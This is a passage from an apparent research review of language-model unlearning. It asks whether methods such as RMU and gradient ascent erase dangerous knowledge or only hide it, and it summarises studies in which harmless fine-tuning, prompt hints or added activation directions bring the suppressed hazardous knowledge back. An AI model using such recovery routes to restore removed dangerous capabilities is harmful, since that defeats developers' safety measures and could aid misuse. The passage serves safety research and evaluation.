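Here h is the list of activations for a token at one chosen layer, h₀ is the same list in the original model, and ‖·‖² is the squared length. The first term pulls the activations for dangerous text towards the point at distance c along u. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were, and α sets how much this second term counts.

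*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) illustrates the effect with a model that should forget that one person's father was a florist and mother a game developer. If RMU moves the activations for the question about the father and the question about the mother to the same point, the later layers receive identical input and have to produce the same answer to both. In practice, the activations move only part of the way. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows that this steering lowers the model's confidence in each next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

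RMU did much less general damage than gradient ascent typically does. In Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights, it cut the biology score from 75.3% to 30.7% but the MMLU score only from 72.6% to 70.6%. In a smaller model, however, it also removed much of the knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues wanted to keep. Their retain set was general Wikipedia text, so nothing in the loss protected those subjects in particular.

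In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a variant that trains models to move the activations for dangerous text from h₀ to h₀ + c u, where u is again a fixed random vector. The combined WMDP score of Zephyr-7B fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, or to 28.2% when they replaced the random vector with a direction associated with truthful answers. Yet a model that met this training target exactly would lose no information, because subtracting c u would restore the original activations for every dangerous text. A model could therefore score at the level of guessing and still hold all the facts.

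### Why hiding is easier than erasing

Catastrophic forgetting and unlearning both lower performance on old material, but through different kinds of training. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to protect the old task, so the damage can spread widely. Unlearning targets one subject and uses a retain term to preserve everything else. Developers also tend to stop at the first solution that lowers the score on the forget set enough.

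Suppose ten neurons each add 0.5 to the score of a dangerous answer, and eight of them also support answers about ordinary biology. Switching off all ten removes the fact but raises the retain loss. Training could instead create a neuron that responds only to dangerous questions and subtracts 5 from the score. This lowers the forget loss just as much without raising the retain loss, so the combined loss is lower.

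None of the four loss functions measures whether the fact is still in the weights. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", points out that a low probability for the forgotten text is not the right target, since a model retrained without that text might also give it some probability.

### Wrappers around old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied what fine-tuning does to an ability in models simple enough to inspect. They listed three possible outcomes: fine-tuning could add a small transformation on top of the old ability, delete the ability, or make the model rely more on a different one. They built some models with Tracr, which converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, the usual design of language models. They trained others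 on strings from an artificial grammar.

One task was to count how often a certain letter occurs in a string. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the models to count a different letter instead, and in some of the data the new letter occurred a fixed number of times more than the old one. A model could then get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding that number. They call this kind of added step a wrapper. The models usually learned one, and the original ability stayed intact. Removing a few weights or neurons often made a model count the old letter again instead of the new one. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could also read out the old answer while the model was giving the new one.

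Language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, behaved similarly. But all of these models were small, and Jain and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning with a low learning rate. Gradient ascent or RMU could in principle do more damage to the underlying ability.

### Neurons that block an answer

Yang and colleagues looked for something like a wrapper in models that had undergone unlearning. They estimated each neuron's influence on a correct answer as

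influence = activation × slope of the answer's probability with respect to that activation.

A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of −0.1 has an influence of −0.2, so it makes the answer less likely. Erasing knowledge should shrink the positive influences, while hiding it can leave them in place and strengthen the negative ones.

They used five common methods, including the four above, to make Llama 3.2 3B forget facts about celebrities. In most of the unlearned models, negative influence grew considerably more than positive influence shrank. With gradient difference, the positive influence fell only in the last layers. The new blocking neurons were mainly in the query and key parts of the attention mechanism, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

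Yang and colleagues also tested a model's intermediate layers after unlearning with gradient difference. They used each layer to pick between the correct answer and a random wrong one. A model without the fact should be right half the time, but in layers 18 to 27 the unlearned model was right only about 20% of the time. Reversing its choices would give the correct answer about 80% of the time, so the activations still carried information about the fact.

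This evidence is limited because the forget set was 5% of 664 questions, or about 33, and the influence scores come from a single estimation method based on slopes at the current activations. But Zhang, Qian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They deleted words from a prompt one at a time to see which ones the model's answer depended on. On questions about news articles, models that still answered correctly after unlearning relied on much the same words as before in 70% of cases, compared with 35% for models that now answered wrongly.

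The researchers then added a short instruction to focus on the neglected words. This restored an average of 51% of the forgotten answers about news and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books, without any change to the weights. They tried several combinations of words for each question, so some of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses. Still, a hint about which words in the question matter shouldn't enable a model to produce a fact it has lost.

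*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) extended TOFU to five languages and found that unlearning mostly changed the later layers, leaving the early layers, where the languages share a representation, largely intact. Adding one fixed direction to the activations while the model was running recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. This resembles Palit and colleagues' finding that, in ordinary fine-tuning, one shared shift hid many facts at once.

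### Directions that many texts share

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, examined which directions unlearning changes most. They recorded activations from all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on forget-set text and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which they vary most. A few components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

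After unlearning, the activations had moved mainly along the dominant components. Xiao and colleagues then retrained the model on some of the forgotten facts and calculated, for each component,

recovery ratio = (value after unlearning − value after retraining) / (value after unlearning − original value).

If unlearning lowers a value from 10 to 2 and retraining raises it to 9.5, the value has regained 7.5 of the 8 it lost, a ratio of 94%. The dominant components often recovered by more than 90%, and the minor ones by much less. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU.

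In a simplified linear model, they derive

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T),

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. When the larger one has recovered by 95%, the smaller one has recovered by only 3%. Dominant components reflect what many texts have in common, so retraining on a few facts corrects them for the others as well. Hinton and Plaut's network recovered its old pairs for much the same reason.

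Xiao and colleagues therefore propose minor component unlearning (MCU), which subtracts the average direction and the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. The forget term of RMU becomes ‖P(h) − c u‖², where P(h) is the activation h after this subtraction. The loss then acts mostly on the minor components.

The researchers tested MCU by unlearning a set of WMDP facts, retraining on 80% of them and testing on the other 20%. MCU made little difference on its own. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity. After RMU and retraining, it scored 54.6%, compared with 53.9% with MCU. MCU helped more when combined with two other techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the output of certain layers to be at right angles to its original value, and Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes common directions from the gradient before each update. Adding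 MCU to this pair lowered the score after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.7% to 26.4% on biology.

Removing 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones left the cybersecurity score at 37.6%, about the same as without MCU. Sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose loss changes little when they are disturbed, did better than MCU on cybersecurity (28.5%) when added to the same pair, but worse on biology.

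### What would count as erasure

A strict test of unlearning would check that the unlearned model contains no more of the knowledge than a reference model that was never exposed to it. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) turn this test into a score in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They run the original model on a question and replace its activations at one layer with those of the reference model. The drop in the log-probability of the answer measures how much of the knowledge that layer held. They then repeat the test with activations from the unlearned model and divide the second drop by the first. If the reference model's activations cause a drop of 2 and the unlearned model's cause a drop of 0.5, the ratio is 0.25, and most of the knowledge remains in that layer. A weighted average over the layers gives a score from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased to the level of the reference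 model).

In a test on 30 small models that had seen the forget set and 30 that had not, the score correctly ordered about 97% of pairs containing one model from each group. However, it detects only knowledge that the original model's later layers can read, so a fact that unlearning had re-encoded in another form would look erased. It also needs a reference model, which is easy to train for invented authors but expensive for a subject like virology.

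The best-known evidence for erasure comes from Li and colleagues. They trained linear probes on the activations of models unlearned with RMU, using half of the WMDP questions for training and the other half for testing. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that extract dangerous answers from Yi-34B. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but failed after 2,500 on the unlearned one. However, they tried this with only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. They concluded that RMU does more than mask the information superficially.

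But a probe reads activations, not the weights that store the facts. If RMU disrupts the processing of a dangerous question at an early layer, the later layers may never retrieve the answer, and a probe will not detect it even if those layers' weights are unchanged. Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers.

Some newer methods come closer to removing knowledge by changing where unlearning acts. Yang and colleagues modified gradient difference to penalize the growth of negative influence. Positive influence then fell across many parts of the network, and the intermediate layers chose the correct answer about half the time, as they should if the fact were gone. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) restricts unlearning to the layers that represent meaning independently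 of language. Training on three languages removed the knowledge in up to twelve, and an analysis of the models' internals gave evidence that it was removed rather than suppressed. Changing deeper layers failed to erase the knowledge, and changing shallower ones ruined the models' multilingual abilities.

The combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU has one of the strongest results on dangerous knowledge, with a biology score after retraining of 26.4%, which is close to guessing. But slow relearning alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was erased, and Xiao and colleagues had no comparison model that had never been exposed to it. Their formula for the recovery ratio predicts that recovery along the minor components would be slow but eventually complete. They argue that more retraining still would not help much, because the minor components differ from text to text and their gradients average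 out.

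## What happens to removed knowledge when training continues

Xiao and colleagues retrained models on some of the unlearned facts and tested them on the rest. Deeb and Roger introduced this design in 2024 to distinguish the return of old knowledge from the learning of new knowledge. If researchers retrain and test a model on the same unlearned facts, a good score could mean either that the facts survived unlearning or that the model learned them again.

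### The held-out-facts test

Deeb and Roger randomly divide the facts to be unlearned into a training part, T, and a test part, V. They unlearn both parts, retrain the model on T and measure its accuracy on V. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing T doesn't help anyone guess V. For example, knowing the year of one historical event is almost no help in guessing the year of another. If retraining on T then raises accuracy on V well above guessing, the answers must have come from the weights. Retraining on T can reveal hidden facts in V because unlearning treated both parts alike. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency to withhold such answers, training on T should weaken that tendency for V as well.

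They applied the test to Llama 3 8B after unlearning with gradient difference, RMU, or training on wrong answers. Three of their forget sets contained knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from several MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without questions that shared information. In the main comparison, unlearning could cost a model at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. They calculated

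recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, the recovery rate would be 88%. The correction for guessing used earlier for WMDP would lower those scores to 60% and 49% and the recovery rate to 81%, which would still mean that most of the knowledge had survived.

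Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical years until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, but retraining still restored much of the forgotten material. The facts therefore can't have stayed in the weights only because unlearning had to protect other abilities.

The result was different for facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it random birth years for invented people and then tried to remove this knowledge. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, close to the 31.2% that a model that had never seen the birth years reached at most after training on T. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They tried only one data set of this kind, but the difference affects how to interpret many other experiments. For example, models also learn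 the invented authors in TOFU by fine-tuning, so unlearning may look more durable on TOFU than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

Deeb and Roger deliberately hid knowledge in a model to check that their test could find it. They taught the model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, which left the weights that had learned the birthdays untouched. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts if unlearning hid each one in a different part of the network, because training on T would then not uncover V. So although a high score on V is strong evidence that knowledge survived, a low score is weaker evidence that it is gone.

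### Relearning from harmless text

Anyone who retrains a model on T already has part of the removed knowledge. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether a model could also recover from text that contains none of the answers, and introduced the term "benign relearning". They asked a Llama 2 7B model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, and it answered "Emily". They then removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from passages of the books and retrained the model on the rest, after which it answered "Hermione Granger" again. They ran the same kind of test with the title of a book by an invented TOFU author. In both cases, the missing name or title came back in more than 70% of tests after light unlearning, and less often after more extensive unlearning.

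They also tested dangerous knowledge, using 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.9. Three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO), applied through a small set of added weights, reduced the average to 1.0–1.7. Further training on harmless public text that didn't answer the test questions then raised it to 5.1–5.2.

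These grades are harder to interpret than accuracy on held-out facts. They measure how relevant an answer is, and unlearned models can write garbled text, so further training could raise the grades partly by making the text readable again. Training a model that never saw the removed material on the same text would show how much of the improvement depends on the old knowledge. Recovery also depended on the form of the test. After RMU, Hu and colleagues could easily restore performance on multiple-choice questions, but they couldn't get the model to complete sentences about the removed material.

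A simpler experiment suggests how a model can relearn an answer from text that doesn't contain it. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" occurred several times. They then made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, and retrained it on lists that ended at "Anthony". The loss on "Mark" fell along with the loss on "Anthony", although "Mark" never appeared in the retraining text. Unlearning had made each name less likely but had not removed the association between them.

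Stronger associations were more likely to return. When the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, the longest retraining restored it in every test. With three occurrences it returned in 23% of tests, and with one it never returned. The retraining text also mattered. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in all tests, a list of women's names in 20%, and gibberish in 9%. Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better when the new text is related to the forgotten material.

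### Sentence structure and topic

"Related" texts could share a topic or a form. Results from BLUR, a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, supported the topic interpretation. BLUR sorted retraining texts into three levels of relevance to the forgotten topic, and the most relevant texts restored the most knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes much of this result to BLUR's design. The three sets of texts differed in size and models trained on each set for one pass, so they received more updates from the larger sets.

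When the researchers trained on every set of text for the same number of steps and took the best score during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even meaningless filler text raised the score about as much as descriptions of the characters. But the score measures how much a model's wording overlaps with the original model's answers, so it could rise because the model has started writing normal sentences again. Taking the best of several scores also favors chance peaks.

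The same researchers got a clearer result with TOFU. They had Llama 2 7B Chat unlearn 10 of the 200 invented authors and tested whether it could give those authors' full names from descriptions. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same words as the test. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining on the questions about the same authors restored no names, however long it lasted, even though some of those questions and answers contained the names the model had to produce. Retraining on the questions about different authors restored forgotten names within a small number of updates.

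To measure the likeness in form, the researchers used

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other / length of the longer text).

Changing "1948" to "1949" takes one edit in four characters, so their similarity is 0.75. The retraining questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for questions about the same authors.

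Most answers began with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", and only the last few words differed. The form of the retraining questions matters because unlearning lowered the probability of the stock phrase more than that of the names. Retraining with other names restored the phrase, and the forgotten names then followed, much as "Mark" followed "Anthony". The gradients in the unlearned model are consistent with this explanation, since questions of the same form as the forgotten ones produced gradients much closer in direction to theirs than questions on the same topic did. The first-order formula implies that a training step on the same-form questions should then lower the loss on the forgotten ones.

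The proposed remedy is to paraphrase the questions in the forget set before unlearning, so that the model can't lower the loss just by suppressing a single formula. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the variants, which reduced the average similarity to the retraining questions from 0.45 to 0.22. Unlearning then suppressed the names and the formula about equally. After 50 steps of unlearning, no name returned at any point during retraining. The model also forgot the names in fewer steps, which did less damage to its other knowledge. On the retain set, the overlap with the correct answers was 0.41 instead of 0.10.

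This remedy looks promising, but the retraining still used the original form of question, so the result doesn't show how well the remedy holds up against more varied data. The facts were also learned in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove. Even if the remedy proves limited, the diagnosis matters for companies that screen customers' fine-tuning data for dangerous topics, because they could miss harmless questions that share the form of the forgotten ones. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that models trained to refuse were even more vulnerable to such questions than unlearned models.

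### Training on the retain set alone

The retain set should be the safest data for later training, because the developer has already used it to decide what the model must keep. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested this with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. They trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then used several methods to make it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. These included SCRUB, which pushes the network's output probabilities on the forget set away from their original values, and circuit breakers, which do the same to its activations.

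After unlearning, the networks recognised about half of the 500 pictures, roughly as many as a network retrained without them. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all the networks further on the retain set alone. The retrained network stayed at about 50%, while networks unlearned with SCRUB, circuit breakers or random labels rose to nearly 100%. The extra training did not help the retrained network recognise the pictures, so the others must have kept information about them. The same pattern appeared with unusual pictures from all ten classes, with a larger network and with other sets of images.

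Unlearned networks behave differently from networks retrained without the removed pictures only when those pictures are unusual. A network will usually classify a typical airplane photograph correctly even if it has never seen it. For dangerous knowledge, the nearest equivalent to an unusual picture would be a specific fact that a model can't infer from the rest of biology.

According to the projection argument, training moves the weights back toward their old values when the original weights already fit the new data. Siddiqui and colleagues have some evidence for this, since less of the forgotten material returned when they replaced the retain set with images the original network had never trained on. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a small network whose weights researchers can interpret. Fine-tuning on unrelated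 data brought erased concepts back, and nearly all of the weight change was in the direction opposite to the original erasure.

The linear model also predicted that harmless training would restore little if unlearning had left performance on the harmless data intact. The image experiments fit this prediction less well. SCRUB and circuit breakers are both designed to preserve performance on the retain set, yet training on that set undid almost all of the forgetting. Either a small remaining error was enough to move the weights back, or the linear model leaves out something important about real networks.

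Siddiqui and colleagues explain the differences between methods by how far unlearning moves the weights. The methods that were easiest to reverse had moved the weights the least, measured as the straight-line distance from the original weights. They also mixed the original and unlearned weights in different proportions. With SCRUB, the mixtures stayed accurate all the way from the original network to the unlearned one, whereas a region of high loss separated the original network from the retrained one. In the valley analogy used earlier to explain forgetting, SCRUB had moved the network only to another spot in the same valley.

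They then designed methods to increase the distance between the original and unlearned networks' weights. One added random noise to every weight, then repaired the network by training it on the retain set. Another directly rewarded distance from the original weights while keeping the loss on the retain set low. Both resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods. A third, which created a region of high loss between the two networks without moving the weights as far, was less effective. The most resistant networks were also the least accurate on new images.

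Moving the weights a long way can't guarantee removal by itself, since they could move in directions unrelated to the forgotten pictures. Adding noise to every weight probably works because it also disturbs the weights that store those pictures. It also lowers accuracy, as one would expect from such an untargeted method.

### Forgetting that cannot be reversed

If an unlearned model doesn't recover the removed knowledge, unlearning may have broken the model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) classifies unlearning by whether retraining can reverse it and whether it also destroys performance on the retain set. In one experiment, the researchers gave Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, 100 consecutive requests to unlearn research abstracts and computer code. They used gradient ascent at different learning rates, then retrained each resulting model on the forgotten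 texts. The figures below show the models' accuracy on the forget set and the retain set.

| | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% |
| Low rate, after unlearning | 16.8% | 14.4% |
| Low rate, after retraining | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| Rate ten times as high, after unlearning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rate ten times as high, after retraining | 2.1% | 1.8% |

At the low rate, retraining repaired a broken model. Accuracy had collapsed on both the retain set and the forget set, and it recovered on both together. It is therefore hard to tell from this recovery whether the forgotten texts had left any specific trace, particularly since the model was retrained on them. At the high rate, the model could not learn the texts even when trained on them directly, though an ordinary model that had never seen them presumably could have. This failure suggests that the model had lost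 its general ability to learn or use language, a much broader loss than that of the chosen texts.

Xu and colleagues could tell the two cases apart before retraining by measuring how far the model's activations had shifted. The average shift on their measure was about 10 at the low rate and 133 at the high rate. Accuracy on the forget set was very low in both cases, so it was much less useful for telling them apart.

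Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found a similar division for dangerous knowledge. They unlearned WMDP material from Llama 3.1 8B with different methods and gave 11 of the resulting models a fixed amount of retraining. They also measured how unlearning had changed each model's sensitivity to its weights, separately for dangerous text, text on neighbouring subjects and general text. For this they used squared gradients much like those in elastic weight consolidation.

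Five methods had changed the model's sensitivity on dangerous text but had little effect on general text. These models regained between 6 and 30 percentage points on WMDP, including 27 for RMU and 30 for a variant of it. Three other methods had hardly changed the model and had removed almost no knowledge, so there was almost none to regain. The last three, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, had also changed the model's sensitivity on general text. Their removal lasted, with at most 1.2 points regained, but these models had also lost much of their general knowledge.

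A general test such as MMLU helps to distinguish the repair of general ability from the recovery of dangerous knowledge. Suppose a model scores about 25% on both WMDP and MMLU after unlearning, and about 55% on both after fine-tuning on school mathematics. The model had lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions of any kind, and the mathematics restored it. The rise on WMDP is therefore no evidence that unlearning had singled out dangerous knowledge and hidden it. If MMLU had stayed near 60% while WMDP rose from 28% to 70%, general repair could not explain the rise. The final model could answer dangerous questions in both cases, which is what matters for safety, but only the second case shows how targeted unlearning failed.

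Xu and colleagues came closest to irreversible forgetting in a working model by applying gradient difference only to the most influential weights. This reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. In a second run, training on half of the retain set raised forget-set accuracy from 37.8% to 46.9%. The first model also lost 14 points on the retain set and regained only two. The researchers call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but the retraining was limited and excluded the forgotten texts. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

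### Predicting recovery from a model's internals

A developer would like to know how easily knowledge will return before releasing a model. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 models that had unlearned invented TOFU authors by one of eight methods. For each question about a forgotten author, they estimated which words the activations in the model's middle and later layers would favour in its output. They counted the author as accessible if any part of the name was among the top ten words even though the model didn't say it. If A is the share of such questions on which the author is accessible, their score is

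J-Access = (A of the unlearned model − A of the reference) / (A of the original model − A of the reference).

The reference is a model that was never exposed to the forgotten authors. If an author is accessible on 80% of questions in the original model, 20% in the reference and 62% in the unlearned model, J-Access is (62 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.7. The actual median was 0.69, and the forgotten authors were more accessible in 85% of the unlearned models than in the reference.

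Song and colleagues then retrained selected models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others, as in the held-out-facts test. They gave the reference model the same training and subtracted its gains from those of the other models. Models with higher J-Access tended to recover more answers, with a rank correlation of 0.35 (0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings agree exactly). These models also tended to need fewer training steps to recover, with a correlation of −0.70 between J-Access and the number of steps.

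These correlations make J-Access useful for comparing many models but not for certifying one. Among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, which are the ones a developer might consider releasing, the correlation with recovery was only 0.18. The measure also couldn't predict which facts would return. Given one fact that came back and one that didn't, it picked the right one about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a retrieval route shared by many facts, so recovery would depend on how thoroughly that route is blocked. The shared shift that Palit and colleagues found in ordinary fine-tuning would have the same effect.

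Training a model to score well on J-Access made its unlearning less durable. When Song and colleagues added the measure to the unlearning loss, the model's score improved, falling from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten answers that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The training had apparently made the names harder for J-Access to detect without removing them from the model.

Some models in the study resisted retraining. Song and colleagues selected models that scored close to 1 on Lee, Kim and Jo's activation-patching measure, which indicates deep erasure. After retraining, those unlearned with gradient difference regained 2.5% of the forgotten answers, and those unlearned with RMU regained none. Models with low scores regained 80% with gradient difference and 70% with RMU. How a developer runs a method can therefore matter more than which method it is. The deeply unlearned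 gradient-difference models also kept more of their general abilities than the shallow ones (0.56 against 0.44 on the study's scale), so a general loss of ability doesn't explain their resistance. The study gives no such figure for RMU.

This is some of the better evidence that unlearning can last in a working language model, but it concerns facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger also found that few such facts could be recovered after unlearning with gradient difference, while most knowledge from pretraining could still be recovered after the same method.

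### Outcomes by kind of later training

Every kind of later training in these experiments restored removed knowledge in some models and restored little or nothing in others.

| Later training | Knowledge returned | Little or nothing returned |
|---|---|---|
| Other facts from the forget set | Pretraining facts (Deeb and Roger); shallow unlearning (Song and colleagues) | Fine-tuned birthdays with two of three methods (Deeb and Roger); deep unlearning (Song and colleagues) |
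| Harmless text with a related topic or form | Names, titles and answers about hazards (Hu and colleagues); authors' names (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*) | Sentence completions after RMU (Hu and colleagues); authors' names after paraphrased unlearning (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*) |
| Retain set | Unusual pictures (Siddiqui and colleagues) | Partial return after unlearning only influential weights (Xu and colleagues) |
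| Unrelated data | Concepts in a small network (*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*) | Abstracts and code (Xu and colleagues); name pair after gibberish (Hu and colleagues) |
| The forget set itself | Abstracts and code after mild unlearning (Xu and colleagues) | The same texts in a broken model (Xu and colleagues) |

The middle rows contain the clearest cases of benign relearning. Given these cases, a company can't safely assume that unlearning will survive its own fine-tuning just because the data are harmless. But the cases don't show that harmless training usually restores dangerous knowledge, because most of the researchers chose data or models where they expected an effect.

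The third possible outcome, savings, has received much less attention. The models in the right-hand column might still have savings, and a comparison like the one Lee and colleagues made with Korean could show whether they do. For biology, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text could serve as the reference.

The language-model experiments also used only brief fine-tuning, often on a few hundred examples or fewer. Continued pretraining involves many more updates, which could gradually erase what is left of the removed knowledge or give it more chances to return.

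## What model size implies for the persistence of unlearning

Most relearning experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and the most capable models are far larger. Extrapolating from the finding that larger models can forget less gives two opposite predictions. The dangerous knowledge K should be harder to remove from a larger model, because K is the old material during unlearning. Once K is suppressed, the suppression becomes the old material in later training, so a larger model should keep it for longer. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which should make K quicker to re-teach.

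### An example with invented numbers

A rough formula for the text needed to re-teach K combines all three effects:

cost = S + (1 − r) × E.

E is the amount of text a model never exposed to K would need to learn it, r is the share of that learning that survived unlearning, and S is the extra text needed to overcome the suppression. The formula is a simplification, since real training weakens the suppression and restores the knowledge at the same time. All the numbers below are invented. S, E and the formula's result are in thousands of tokens.

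| | r | E | S | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.4 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Large model, moderately lasting suppression | 0.7 | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| Large model, very lasting suppression | 0.7 | 50 | 90 | 105 |

Both large models retain more of K and need half as much text to learn new material. The large model regains K sooner than the small one if S is 40, at the same time if S is 65, and later if S is 90. In the last row, although 70% of the knowledge survived, the large model also relearns more slowly than a never-exposed model of its size, which would need 50.

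### How much larger models lose

Even if a larger model resists ordinary forgetting, its dangerous knowledge isn't necessarily harder to suppress, because unlearning targets that knowledge directly and can continue until the model scores low on tests of it. Size may matter more for how far the effects of unlearning spread. If different abilities overlap less in a larger model, unlearning should do less harm to the rest of the model, but it may also miss other forms of the same knowledge.

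Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, found signs of this in models with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million weights. They trained the models from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people, along with questions about half of them. The models could answer most questions about the second half too. For some people in that second half, the researchers unlearned one attribute at a time, such as the employer, using only questions and answers. They then tested the models by asking the questions and by having them complete sentences from the biographies.

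After gradient ascent, models of every size did badly on the questions, but the larger ones could still complete more of the biographies. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the model, produced a similar trend. Training the models to answer "I don't know" hardly affected their ability to complete the biographies. The larger models had lost a way of retrieving the facts while keeping more of the facts, so a test that used only questions would not have shown the difference.

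Part of this trend may come from the training settings. Krishnan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 for the two smaller models and 0.00008 for the two larger ones, and they gave the retain set slightly more weight in the larger ones. The unlearning was therefore gentler in the larger models. Nobody retrained the models afterwards, so the experiment gives evidence about r but not about S or E.

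The same study found that facts that appeared often in the training data were harder to remove at every model size. One group of people appeared in ten times as many biographies as the others. In the smallest model, unlearning lowered scores on questions about both groups to below 20%, but the score for completing biographies remained about 20 points higher for the frequent group. Krishnan and colleagues saw a similar effect with real facts, such as capital cities, in OLMo 7B. Dangerous details are probably rare in pretraining text, which should make them easier to remove. However, Huang and colleagues found that larger models are better at learning rare material, so this advantage may shrink as models grow.

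A study of larger models found little difference in forgetting. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on TOFU's questions about invented authors, then made them unlearn 10% of the material. Before unlearning, the larger models reproduced the answers more exactly. According to the fitted curve, a model ten times as large scored about 1.9 times as high on the original questions and 1.3 times as high on paraphrased ones.

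Unlearning removed most of this difference. In fitted curves, the score for overlap with the forgotten answers was about 0.39 in the smallest model and 0.41 in the largest, while the score for retained abilities rose with model size from about 0.40 to 0.60. These figures are for the researchers' own method, margin self-correction (MASC). It lowers the score of a forgotten token only until that token no longer scores clearly above the most likely alternatives, and it stops training once enough tokens reach this point. This rule itself pushes models of different sizes towards a similar level of forgetting. SimNPO has no such rule but produced much the same pattern, which makes the result more convincing.

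Models with equal scores may still retain different amounts of knowledge. Before any training on TOFU, the smallest model scored 0.20 on the original questions and the largest 0.43. A score near 0.4 after unlearning could therefore mean that the small model had kept something and the large one nothing. It could also reflect stock phrases that both models learned from the retained authors. A reference model of each size, fine-tuned only on those authors, would help settle this. The larger models probably also had better general abilities already, so their higher retained scores don't prove that they lost less. Di Gennaro and colleagues did not test relearning, and the facts they used were learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

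The evidence on size is mixed for models that handle both images and text. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) found that a LLaVA-1.5 model with 13 billion parameters kept its general abilities better through unlearning than one with 7 billion. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) compared Qwen3-VL models that had to forget particular people. The 8-billion-parameter model retained the least about them, but its accuracy on the material it should have kept fell to 64%. The 4-billion-parameter model kept 94% accuracy on that material but revealed much more about the forgotten people.

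The relationship between model size and recovery through prompts, without further training, varies with the subject. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that prompts recovered less about Harry Potter from larger models after either of two unlearning methods (correlations of −0.92 and −0.96). For facts about politicians, recovery rose with model size under one of those methods (+0.87). In a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, the prompts raised the score on politicians from 30.3% to 48.7%.

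### Whether size protects the suppression

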